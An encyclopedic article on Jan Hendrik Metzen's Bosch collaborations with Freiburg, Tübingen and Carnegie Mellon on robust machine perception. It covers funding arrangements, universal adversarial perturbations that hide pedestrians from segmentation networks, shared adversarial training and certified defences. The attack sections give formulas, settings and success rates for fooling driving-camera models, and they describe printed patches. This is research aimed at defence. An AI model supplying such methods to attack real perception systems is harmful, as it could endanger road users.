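# Jan Hendrik Metzen's research with university groups on robust machine perception

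## Metzen's role at Bosch and how the collaborations were organised

Jan Hendrik Metzen, a computer scientist, worked from March 2016 to August 2024 at Bosch, the German engineering company and car-parts supplier. His main subject there was robust machine perception, which concerns whether a system that interprets camera images still gives the right answer when someone tampers with the image or the scene is unusual. He published much of this work with university groups, and four professors recur among the co-authors. He worked with Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg on attacks on image segmentation; with Frank Hutter, also of Freiburg, on the automatic design of neural networks; with Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen on defences and the search for errors; and with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University on provable defences. A handful of doctoral researchers, most of whom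 belonged to both Bosch and a university, did a large share of the work.

### From robotics to perception to language models

Metzen came to computer vision from robotics. According to Metzen's curriculum vitae, Metzen completed a diploma in computer science at Münster in 2006, then did research in Bremen at the university and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). This research covered brain-computer interfaces, robot learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Metzen received a doctorate from the University of Bremen in 2014, while already leading a DFKI team of about ten. The curriculum vitae and a staff profile, Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Jan Hendrik Metzen*, also list Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a system with few trials, among the Bremen topics. It is fairly closely related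 to Metzen's later work on neural architecture search.

Metzen joined Bosch in March 2016. The company founded its AI research unit, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), in early 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018). Metzen worked there as a research scientist until the end of 2019 and from January 2020 as Senior Expert for "Robust Scalable Perception", a post that included technical leadership in deep learning across the Bosch group. Architecture search ran alongside the robustness work because Bosch's products use many kinds of chip, and designing a network by hand for each kind is slow and expensive.

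Since leaving Bosch, Metzen has worked on large language models at Aleph Alpha Research, part of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. He co-wrote *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (Abdessaied, Baranowski and colleagues, March 2026) with 35 others, which describes models of up to 70 billion parameters that read text as raw bytes instead of entries from a fixed vocabulary. The paper reports better tolerance of spelling variants as one advantage, so Metzen's work still touches on robustness, though the inputs are now text.

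### An attack on a driving camera

When a car's front camera films a pedestrian on a crossing, the software that plans the car's path needs the pedestrian's outline, not just the fact that one is somewhere in the picture. Semantic segmentation provides the outline by assigning a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture.

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), often scaled from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation, usually written δ, is a second grid of the same size that an attacker computes and adds to the first so that the network gives a wrong output. The perturbation bound ε limits how much the attacker may change the image. Under the usual rule, given in Yatsura's doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial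 Patch Attacks* (2024), which grew out of work with Metzen, no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. With ε = 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, each colour value may move up or down by up to 4 per cent of the full range. On the scale from 0 to 255, which many papers use, that is about 10 steps, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 110 and 130. After such a change, the network may label a pedestrian on a crossing as road, although a person would still see the pedestrian.

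Random noise of that size rarely does much harm. An attacker who knows the network's weights can do far more by using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to work out whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image makes the output worse. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction at once: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the image and ∇L the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved beyond the bound. Neither method searches all possible perturbations, because there are far too many. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the network is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded.

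For each training image of the crossing, adversarial training first computes a perturbation that increases the current network's loss L as much as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where x is the image, y is the correct labelling and the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the bound. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent is used to approximate it. Training is slower because every update includes an attack. Adversarial training also gives no guarantee of robustness, and new attacks can break defences of this kind. Certified robustness addresses this weakness with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change a given prediction.

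Yatsura acknowledges that results on small pixel changes alone reveal little about the danger to deployed systems. An attacker usually needs access to the software inside the car to alter a digital image. Two variants are easier to carry out. A universal perturbation is one pattern that works on many different images, and an attacker could in principle print it on a semi-transparent sticker and put it on the lens. An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker may change in any way, such as a printed sign beside the road. Yatsura points out that one successful patch would work against every car with the same perception component. An attacker could therefore target a manufacturer's whole fleet, which is an obvious worry for a company that supplies many carmakers.

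### Doctoral researchers with two institutions

The most common link between Bosch and the universities was a doctoral researcher who worked inside the company. Bosch provided the post and an industrial supervisor, a professor supervised on the academic side, and the university examined the thesis and awarded the degree. The clearest example is Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi, whom Bosch listed among its people as a doctoral student in the deep learning group. In that listing, Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi*, Mummadi names Volker Fischer at Bosch and Thomas Brox at Freiburg as supervisors.

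Metzen wrote papers with all three but is not one of them. A list of co-authors usually doesn't show which senior authors were supervisors and which were colleagues.

Mummadi's case also bears on who chose the problem. Before the doctorate, Mummadi wrote a master's thesis at Freiburg on how far adversarial perturbations can damage semantic segmentation. Mummadi listed only Freiburg as an affiliation on the 2017 paper about universal perturbations, written with Metzen, Brox and Fischer, but listed both Freiburg and Bosch on the 2019 paper about training against them. Mummadi was therefore working on the topic before having the double affiliation. However, two Bosch researchers were already co-authors in 2017, so the choice of problem cannot simply be credited to the university.

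Thomas Elsken followed a similar route in architecture search. The survey *Neural Architecture Search*, by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), lists Elsken's affiliations as Bosch and Freiburg, Metzen's as Bosch only and Hutter's as Freiburg only. The University of Freiburg's publication list has five works by these three between 2017 and 2021, two of them with further co-authors. Elsken's Freiburg doctoral thesis, *Efficient and practical neural architecture search* (2021), covers the same ground as the joint papers, with one exception. Its study of why a popular family of search methods breaks down on new problems matches a 2020 paper that Elsken wrote with Arber Zela, Brox, Hutter and others, without Metzen. The Freiburg groups evidently contributed problems of their own. By the time of a 2021 workshop paper by Elsken, Staffler and colleagues, *Bag of Tricks for Neural Architecture Search*,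 Elsken listed only Bosch.

Maksym Yatsura, who gave Bosch and Tübingen on joint papers, is the example in which Metzen's part is easiest to trace. Each of the thesis's three main chapters rests on a paper with Metzen:

- a 2021 method that learns how to tune an attack on a model whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, with Hein as third author;
- BagCert, a 2021 defence of image classifiers against patches, by Metzen and Yatsura alone;
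- Demasked Smoothing, a 2023 defence of segmentation models against patches, with Hein and two further co-authors.

Hein and Seong Joon Oh examined Yatsura's thesis (2025), and the oral examination took place on 23 January 2025. The University of Tübingen's record lists Hein as the only adviser, yet one chapter comes from a paper without any Tübingen professor among its authors. Metzen clearly contributed a lot to the research, whatever his formal standing in Tübingen. He did have a formal role at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, as one of the examiners of Nakka (2022), *Understanding Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Attacks*.

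Valentyn Boreiko, who worked with Metzen on finding systematic errors, also listed both Bosch and Tübingen as affiliations. Niclas Popp, Metzen and Hein published a 2024 paper on training image models with synthetic images instead of photographs. They found that a model trained this way performs better on real images if it learns to copy the internal features of a larger model, a technique called feature distillation.

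The work with Carnegie Mellon was organised differently. On the 2018 paper about scaling up provable defences, the professor, Kolter, listed both Carnegie Mellon and Bosch as affiliations, while the doctoral researcher Eric Wong listed only Carnegie Mellon.

### The professors' posts and the money

Kolter's double affiliation reflected jobs at both Bosch and Carnegie Mellon. In June 2018 Bosch opened a research laboratory in Pittsburgh, planned for up to 20 AI specialists, and hired Kolter as chief scientist for AI. He kept his university post and continued teaching. Bosch also promised Carnegie Mellon more than $8 million for research through 2023, and Kolter was to direct the funded projects. In *Zico Kolter*, his biography for the learning and control conference L4DC, he wrote that BCAI funded much of his group's research.

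A year later Bosch reached a comparable agreement with Freiburg. The University of Freiburg (2019) announced €6.4 million for Hutter's basic research until the end of 2022, with posts for up to twelve doctoral candidates. These posts were at the university, unlike Mummadi's place in a Bosch research group. Hutter's affiliation changed at about the same time. The 2018 survey lists him only at Freiburg, but *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019), a September 2019 criticism of the quality of experiments in the field, lists him at both Freiburg and BCAI. Around 2023 *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, a profile on the German learning platform KI-Campus, gave his Bosch title as Chief Expert for automated machine learning. His first joint paper with Elsken and Metzen dates from 2017, so they were working together before the large grant.

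Brox and Hein's documented tie to Bosch is the supervision of doctoral researchers. Tübingen also has an arrangement with the company called Industry on Campus, under which Bosch sends its own scientists to work at the university. The university names two, Leonel Rozo and Dan Zhang. Rozo applies differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to help machines such as robot arms learn complex motions. Zhang studies why machine learning models fail, how to make them cope with data unlike their training data, and how they might detect things they have no concept for. This work is close to Metzen's field, and Zhang co-authored Metzen's 2023 paper on the systematic errors of image classifiers.

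Both of the professors with Bosch posts have since taken on prominent roles elsewhere. Kolter now heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, sits on the board of OpenAI, and is co-founder and chief technical adviser of the AI security company Gray Swan AI. He still has the title of Chief Expert at Bosch's American subsidiary. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board, it named Kolter as chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. Hutter is on leave from the Freiburg chair, according to his speaker's biography for RAISE Summit (*Frank Hutter*), and runs Prior Labs, a start-up that builds AI models for tables of data. He also leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which announced on 4 May 2026 that the German software company SAP was taking over Prior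 Labs (*PriorLabs acquired by SAP*, 2026).

### What each side gained, and who could steer

Bosch and the universities gave similar reasons for working together. Carnegie Mellon wrote that industry's need for specialists increasingly exceeded the supply, and that the partnership would help by training more of them. Bosch wanted safe and robust AI for its products, and Hutter's methods to make machine learning easier to apply throughout the company. Hutter spoke of making the technology usable by non-experts, for example in small firms. The ELLIS Institute made a similar case in 2026 for the start-up's sale to SAP, saying that a large company's support would bring research to practical problems sooner and that the start-up would stay committed to open research. All of them stood to benefit, but the collaborations did provide money and doctoral posts, and a supplier has good reason to bring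 a problem like the fleet-wide patch attack to a university.

The obvious concern is that a funder will also choose the research questions. Freiburg replied that Hutter had designed the research programme independently, based on a vision shared with Bosch. That is reassuring about the programme's content, but a sponsor also has influence earlier, when it decides which professor to fund. In Pittsburgh the university and the sponsor were barely separate, since Kolter directed the sponsored projects and was also the sponsor's chief scientist. None of this means that Bosch distorted any result. Kolter was already working on provable defences when Bosch hired him, so the company seems to have supported an existing agenda. Bosch probably had more influence on doctoral researchers inside the company. Yatsura's thesis, for example, falls squarely within the area that Metzen was employed to cover.

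The publication terms were generous, at least in Freiburg. Hutter's results were to appear in scientific journals and the software was to be open source, while Bosch would develop selected findings further for its products. Neither university's announcement covers who would own any patents, and Metzen lists none in his curriculum vitae. Open-source code does not settle patent ownership, because a company can let others publish a program and still hold a patent on its method.

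Yatsura's experiments used three public image collections, CIFAR10, ImageNet and ADE20K, so other groups could repeat them without Bosch's permission. This made closed data, another common worry about industrial research, less of a problem. The drawback is that the experiments did not measure how well the methods would work on the cameras in Bosch's own products.

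## Universal perturbations against image segmentation, and training against them

Metzen's work with Thomas Brox's group in Freiburg began with attacks and later turned to defence. By early 2017 many researchers had fooled image classifiers with small perturbations, but few had tried this on semantic segmentation. Metzen, Brox, Volker Fischer of Bosch and Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi wrote two papers on such attacks that year. Mummadi's name appears in both as "Mummadi Chaithanya Kumar", so some citations give the surname as Kumar.

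### Hiding pedestrians, one image at a time

In the workshop paper *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to make every pedestrian disappear from a network's output. They used Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes in which every pixel is labeled with a class.

To hide pedestrians, the team set a target output in which each pedestrian pixel took the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, such as road or wall, and every other pixel kept the label the network had already given it. They then used a version of projected gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to this target, changing every colour value by 1 at each step on a scale from 0 to 255.

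With ε at about 10, the noise hid over 85% of the pedestrian pixels, while more than 97% of the background kept its label. Noise added only to the pedestrians still hid most of them.

The attack had one large practical weakness, which was that the attacker needed each image in advance to compute the noise for it. Someone who tampers with a lens or a street scene does not know which frames the camera will record.

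### One pattern for every street scene

A universal perturbation removes that requirement. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2017, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues looked for one that would control the whole segmentation. It was not obvious that one existed, because a network labels each pixel from a wide area around it. These areas overlap, so an attacker can't adjust the noise for one pixel without affecting its neighbours.

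They gave the attacker two goals. The first was to make the network output the same street scene whatever the camera films. This would suit an attack on a stationary surveillance camera, for example by burglars who want the system to report an empty shop. In a moving car, a frozen scene would soon look wrong, so the second goal was to hide one class, pedestrians, and leave the rest of the segmentation unchanged.

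The method for both goals is an averaged gradient. For a perturbation δ, training images x₁ to xₘ and target segmentations t₁ to tₘ, each step computes

g = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(xₖ + δ, tₖ)

and then replaces δ with δ − α · sign(g), clipped to the range from −ε to ε. L measures the distance between the network's output and the target, and α is the step size, here 1. A colour value therefore moves whichever way helps on average over all the images. The team took 60 such steps.

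Even with averaging, the pattern can overfit, meaning that it adapts to details of the training images and works less well on new ones. At 1024 × 512 pixels with three colours, δ has almost 1.6 million adjustable values, and only 1,700 of the training images contained pedestrians. To limit overfitting, the team computed a square tile of 512 × 512 pixels and repeated it across the picture, which halved the number of values. Smaller tiles hid even more pedestrians on new images but spoiled more of the background. The fixed-scene attack needed no tile, since it had 2,975 images and the same target for all of them.

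Pedestrians fill little of a typical street scene, so when all pixels counted equally, the pedestrian attack hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels while preserving 96% of the background. The team therefore put nearly all the weight on the pedestrian pixels. They also ignored any pixel that already had the desired label with more than 75% confidence, so that the optimisation concentrated on the remaining pixels.

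These are the results on 500 validation images, which the team had not used to compute the patterns:

| ε (scale 0 to 255) | Pixels matching the fixed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 10 a person notices the noise only on close inspection. The fixed-scene result is more striking because the real street and the target street had nothing in common. The pedestrian attack worked less well than its 92% figure suggests, because it also changed 14% of the background. Metzen and colleagues thought the patchy output would make someone suspicious if they looked closely. Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly, so not knowing the image does make the attack less effective.

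The fixed-scene pattern looks like a faint drawing of the target street, with horizontal and vertical edges where the buildings should be. The team tentatively suggests that networks become robust to changes in contrast during training, which is normally desirable, and that faint edges in the noise may therefore affect the output more than strong edges in the photograph.

An attacker may not know exactly which network or camera a car uses, so the team tried the patterns, unchanged, on CamVid, another collection of driving scenes. The results were only somewhat worse. With one pattern, 78% of pixels matched the fixed scene, and the other pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background.

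Changing the network made a much bigger difference. The team measured this with intersection over union (IoU), which for each class is the area where the output and the correct labelling overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The fixed-scene pattern, computed on one network, cut the IoU of another, PSPNet, from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the IoU between PSPNet's output and the attacker's target was only 9.5%, so the noise ruined the segmentation without producing the scene the attacker wanted. That failure could still be dangerous in a car.

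Metzen and colleagues noted that the attack required exact control over the digital image, so it was not yet a physical attack. At the time, they knew of no practical attack on an automated driving or surveillance system.

### Three kinds of risk

Two years later, at ICCV 2019, the Freiburg and Bosch researchers presented a defence in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018). They argued that most research on defences had made the problem harder than necessary by letting the attacker choose a new perturbation for every image. An attacker who puts a semi-transparent sticker on the lens must use the same one for all images. Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter had shown in 2019 that such a sticker works on a real camera.

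The argument rests on three definitions. Each is an average of the loss L over images x with correct answers y, and δ may be any perturbation within the bound, including no change at all:

- Expected risk is the average of L(x, y), with no attacker.
- Universal risk is the maximum over δ of the average of L(x + δ, y). The attacker picks one perturbation for all images.
- Adversarial risk is the average of the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y). The attacker picks a perturbation for each image.

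Universal and adversarial risk differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the average, but this can change the result a great deal. Suppose a network labels two images, A and B, correctly. Perturbation p fools it on A only, perturbation q fools it on B only, and nothing else within the bound fools it. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the adversarial risk is 100%, because an attacker can use p on A and q on B. The universal risk is 50%, since the same perturbation must be used on both images and can fool the network on only one. The expected risk, which is measured without perturbations, is zero.

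The three risks always satisfy expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ adversarial risk. The first inequality holds because an attacker limited to a single perturbation for all images can choose one that changes nothing. The second holds because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also use the same one every time.

Standard adversarial training minimises a mixture of expected and adversarial risk. This protects against universal perturbations, because adversarial risk is an upper bound on universal risk. But the bound is loose, so the network learns to resist attacks that an attacker limited to universal perturbations can't carry out, and it loses accuracy on ordinary images in the process.

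### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Training directly on the universal risk would be ideal but far too slow, because a good universal perturbation takes many images to compute and would have to be recomputed after every update to the network.

Shared adversarial training is a compromise in which Mummadi and colleagues split each batch of training images into groups, which they call heaps. They compute one perturbation per group, again using the averaged gradient, and add it to every image in the group before updating the network's weights. When each group contains only one image, the method is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

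Larger groups give a tighter bound on the universal risk. For example, if each of four images can be fooled only by its own perturbation, an attacker who chooses one perturbation per image fools all four, a risk of 100%. With one perturbation per pair, the attacker fools one image in each pair, so the risk is 50%. With one perturbation for all four, the risk is 25%, which is the universal risk. Merging two groups can only take options away from the attacker, so the risk falls or stays the same as groups grow, and it never drops below the universal risk. These relations hold exactly only if the attack finds the worst perturbation each time, which it does not in practice.

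The team also had to cap the loss. Without a cap, the shared perturbation tends to cause extremely confident errors on a few images in the group and leave the others unaffected, because this raises the average loss most. With the cap, an image's loss stops increasing once the network's probability for the correct class has fallen to 0.2.

Sharing adds almost no computing time, because standard adversarial training already needs a gradient for every image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, one pass through the training data took 189 seconds with either method. Two earlier defences, which train against stored universal perturbations, took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds and gave worse results.

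### The gain and its cost

The team measured robustness as the smallest ε at which they could find a universal perturbation that fooled the network on 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network had a robustness of 14.9 and an accuracy of 93.25%. Shared training in groups of 64 raised robustness to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 at 90% accuracy. Most of the improvement to 44.1 came from adversarial training itself, since the standard version reached about 38 at nearly the same accuracy. Groups of eight did little better than the standard version. On 200 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, shared training raised robustness from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

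Cityscapes was the harder test. According to Mummadi and colleagues, nobody had scaled adversarial training to segmentation before. They reused the fixed target scene from 2017 and counted an attack as successful when 95% of pixels matched it. They also tried universal attacks that accept any wrong output, and attacks on single images. To compare the two defended networks fairly, they chose settings that gave both an IoU of roughly 45% on clean images. The table gives the smallest ε for a successful attack, on the scale from 0 to 255.

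| Attack on Cityscapes | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, fixed target scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, any wrong output | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Computed for each image | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

At 111.7, the perturbation can shift each colour value by more than two fifths of the full range, and the target street visibly dominates the picture.

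The bottom row shows that shared training was only about half as good as standard training against image-specific attacks. Mummadi and colleagues attribute this to what each attacker can do. An attacker who knows the image can weaken existing structure, such as the edges of a windowsill, as well as add new structure. A universal perturbation can only add structure, because nobody knows in advance where the edges will be. Shared training mostly teaches the network to ignore added structure. It therefore makes sense against a sticker on the lens, but is a poor choice if the attacker might get into the software and alter each frame.

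All of these figures are upper bounds on robustness, because a single search procedure found an attack that succeeds at each reported ε and weaker attacks might succeed too. The CIFAR-10 results give some idea of the noise. As the team raised the ε used in one series of standard training runs from 18 to 22 and then 26, the measured robustness rose from 55.8 to 93.3 and then fell to 63.8. Some of that may be luck in training, but the search probably also missed smaller perturbations. The Cityscapes test used only 16 images, so its exact values are even less reliable. The ranking of the two methods against universal attacks is more believable, since the gap is wide and appears in both kinds of attack.

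These numbers are not directly comparable with those of 2017, when the fixed-scene attack on an undefended network matched 96.3% of pixels at ε = 20. The two networks already differed on clean images, where the earlier one had an IoU of 64.8% and the later one 49.3%.

### Mummadi's later work

Mummadi then turned from attacks to ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur and frost. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on images repainted in the style of artworks cope better with such damage, and had credited a greater reliance on shape over texture. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, a study with Metzen but without Brox, found evidence against this explanation. A network trained with outline drawings relied on shape even more than one trained with repainted images, yet it got only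 62.0% of damaged images right, against 77.6% for repainting and 64.7% for normal training. The benefit seems to come from the variety of styles. Brox did co-write Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, which describes how a trained network can adapt to damaged images without the correct answers, by making its predictions more confident while keeping them varied. This raised the accuracy of an already robust network from 58% to 68.6%, although a modified version of an older method did about as well on that network. The adaptation lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

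### Segmentation models in 2025 and 2026

Segmentation models are still easy to attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluates many of them on Cityscapes and two other datasets, under several image-specific attacks and simulated image damage. It concludes that adversarial training helps but leaves a large gap in reliability. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that segmentation has still received less attention than classification, which may partly explain the gap. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained more robust models by training against a stronger attack, which starts at the pixels where the network is least certain and spreads from there.

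Universal perturbations also work on much newer models. Meta's SAM3 segments whatever a user names in a short phrase, such as "yellow bus", in images and video. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation from 100 short videos with ε = 10 of 255, the same bound as in 2017. Averaged over three SAM3-family models, it cut the mean IoU for text prompts from 70.24% to 4.61% on video, and a version for still images cut it from 78.42% to 3.96%. The attack did less damage when users drew a box around the object. In one set of videos, SAM3's score with boxes fell from 88.3% to 39.6%.

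In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) needed only 100 images to train their perturbation. At ε = 8 of 255, it reduced SAM3's average precision, a score for finding the right objects and outlining them well, from 59.43 to 18.73. At ε = 4, the score fell only to 56.73. The perturbation also worked unchanged on SAM3's successor, SAM3.1.

The two teams report very different results for an older attack. Much the same group as Zhou and colleagues had designed it for SAM2 in *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025). When Wang and colleagues adapted it to SAM3, the score dropped only to 56.82, whereas Zhou and colleagues report that it reduced the IoU for text prompts on video to 1.18%. The teams used different bounds, training data and scores, but the contrast is still a good reason not to conclude much from a failed attack.

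Simple defences did not help much. Zhou and colleagues tried distorting the images and removing parts of the network. Wang and colleagues tried rephrasing the prompts, which ruined performance on clean images. They also retrained the model's final layers on perturbed images, but the original perturbation still reduced the score to 20.84. Neither team trained the whole model adversarially, with shared perturbations or otherwise. The results therefore show that SAM3 is vulnerable as released, but not whether the 2019 approach would protect it.

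Physical attacks have also advanced since 2017. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers printed an adversarial patch on a sheet of A4 paper, fixed it to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the person from an approaching car. The object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects, found the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank but missed the person when the patch was printed on it. The researchers ran the detector on recorded video and did not test a segmentation model or a car's brakes. Shared training addresses a different threat, because the changes within a patch are not limited to a small ε.

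## Proving that an attack cannot succeed

Mummadi's robustness figures depend on the attack used to measure them. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) showed how much the attack matters in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*. They took an attack that tries random coloured squares and uses only the classifier's output scores, and trained small networks to choose the squares' size and colour. With 500 tries per image, one defended CIFAR-10 classifier still got 69.5% of images right under the best hand-tuned version and 63.9% under the learned one. Its reference figure under stronger attacks was 43.2%.

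Certified robustness avoids this problem, because a proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. A network's true robustness lies between the share of images with a proof and the share on which the best known attack fails. The gap can be wide, since a network may resist every attack on an image without anyone being able to prove it.

### A bound on the worst output

Metzen's paper with Zico Kolter, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), is about training networks for which such proofs are possible. For a picture of a handwritten 7, the margin against the digit 1 is the network's score for 7 minus its score for 1. If this margin stays above zero under every allowed perturbation, and the same holds for the other eight wrong digits, the answer is certified. Finding the exact minimum margin is far too slow for a large network, so Wong, Schmidt and colleagues compute a number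 that can't be higher than the minimum. If that number is positive for every wrong digit, the answer is certified.

The difficulty comes from the network's ReLU units, which pass on a positive input z unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Suppose that, over all allowed perturbations, the input to one unit lies between −1 and 3. The method replaces the unit's bent line with a triangle that contains it. The output must then be at least 0, at least z, and at most 0.75(z + 1), the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. For a general range from ℓ to u, the upper line is u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). Units whose range lies entirely on one side of zero need no triangle and add no error.

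The triangles allow everything the real network can do, plus some things it can't. A positive bound therefore proves that the attack cannot succeed, but a negative one may only mean that the triangles were too loose.

With the triangles in place, finding the smallest margin is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving one for every image would still be slow. But every linear program has a dual, a companion problem in which any permissible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the original. Wong and Kolter had found in 2017 that a second network, the dual network, produces such a solution directly. It runs backwards from the output, using the same weights transposed. At each ReLU it multiplies by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ), here 0.75, if it could be either. The result at the input is a weight νᵢ for each colour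 value, and the bound has the form

margin ≥ a(x) − ε · Σ|νᵢ| − s

Here a(x) is a linear function of the unperturbed image and s is the allowance for the triangles. The middle term is the most an attacker can gain by moving each value by ε. With three colour values, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and ε = 0.1, this gain is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35.

The method needs the range of each unit to construct the triangles, so it works through the network one layer at a time, using the bounds on earlier layers to compute those on the next. Training then minimises the loss at these worst-case outputs instead of the ordinary ones. The 2018 paper derives the dual of each common building block separately, so that a program can assemble the dual of a whole network. This extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

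### Estimating the bound with random numbers

Computing Σ|νᵢ| exactly takes a lot of computation because every unit in every layer requires the same kind of sum. The earlier method, from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), sent a separate vector through the dual network for each input value and for each ReLU whose range crosses zero. In the worst case, doubling the number of units quadrupled the work. The paper called this "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggested random projections as one way to reduce the computation.

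Wong and colleagues used random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the absolute value of 2r₁ − r₂ + 0.5r₃ has a median of exactly 3.5, the sum of the absolute weights. To estimate such sums, the team sent a fixed number of random vectors, usually 50, through the dual network and took the median absolute value of the results. Computing time then grows linearly with the size of the network. The estimate is needed only in training. At test time the bound can be computed exactly, so the certificate doesn't depend on the random numbers.

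On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ten random vectors gave about the same test error as the exact bound. A network that had previously taken hours to train now took less than a minute per pass through the training data on a single graphics card. The largest network in the paper had 4.2 million parameters.

### Cascades and a mistake in their certificates

Training on the bound tends to restrict a network so much that many of its weights become zero. Wong and colleagues therefore trained several networks in a row, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. In use, this cascade returns the answer of the first network that can certify its answer.

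The table gives the provable error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong or cannot certify, with the ordinary error in brackets. Both values of ε are on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Best earlier bound | Best single network | Best cascade, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 5.8% | 3.67% (1.08%) | 3.13% (3.13%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 80% | 46.11% (31.72%) | 36.41% (35.93%) |

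The paper's main claims were reductions from 5.8% to 3.1% and from 80% to 36.4%, both achieved with cascades. Neither result is validly proven, because Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every network in it certifies correctly.

Suppose network A can't certify its answer for a picture of a 7, but network B, the next in line, certifies "7". The cascade answers 7 and issues a certificate. An attacker then changes the picture slightly, within ε, so that A now certifies "1". Because A comes first, the cascade answers 1 without reaching B, even though B's certificate is still true and B would still output 7.

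Mangal and colleagues attacked the published MNIST cascades and found successful perturbations for 82% to 89% of the images that the cascades had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a certified accuracy of 96% on test images but was right on only 11% under attack. The CIFAR-10 cascades gave false certificates for only 10% to 18% of such images. The researchers did not test the residual cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because its public version contained only one network.

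The single-network results are unaffected and still a large improvement, from 5.8% to 3.67% on MNIST and from 80% to 46.11% on CIFAR-10. But the defense reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. The best CIFAR-10 network got almost a third of them wrong, whereas the undefended network in Mummadi's experiments got about 7% wrong. Cascades reduced this accuracy further, raising the small MNIST network's error on unperturbed images from 1.37% to 3.13%.

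The paper acknowledges that its method still could not scale to ImageNet. In a footnote, it also acknowledges the irony of having "scaling" in the title when the experiments stop at CIFAR-10.

### Voting against patches

The 2018 method assumes a small change to every colour value, whereas an adversarial patch can change a few of them completely. Metzen's certified patch defences therefore limit how many votes a patch can affect instead.

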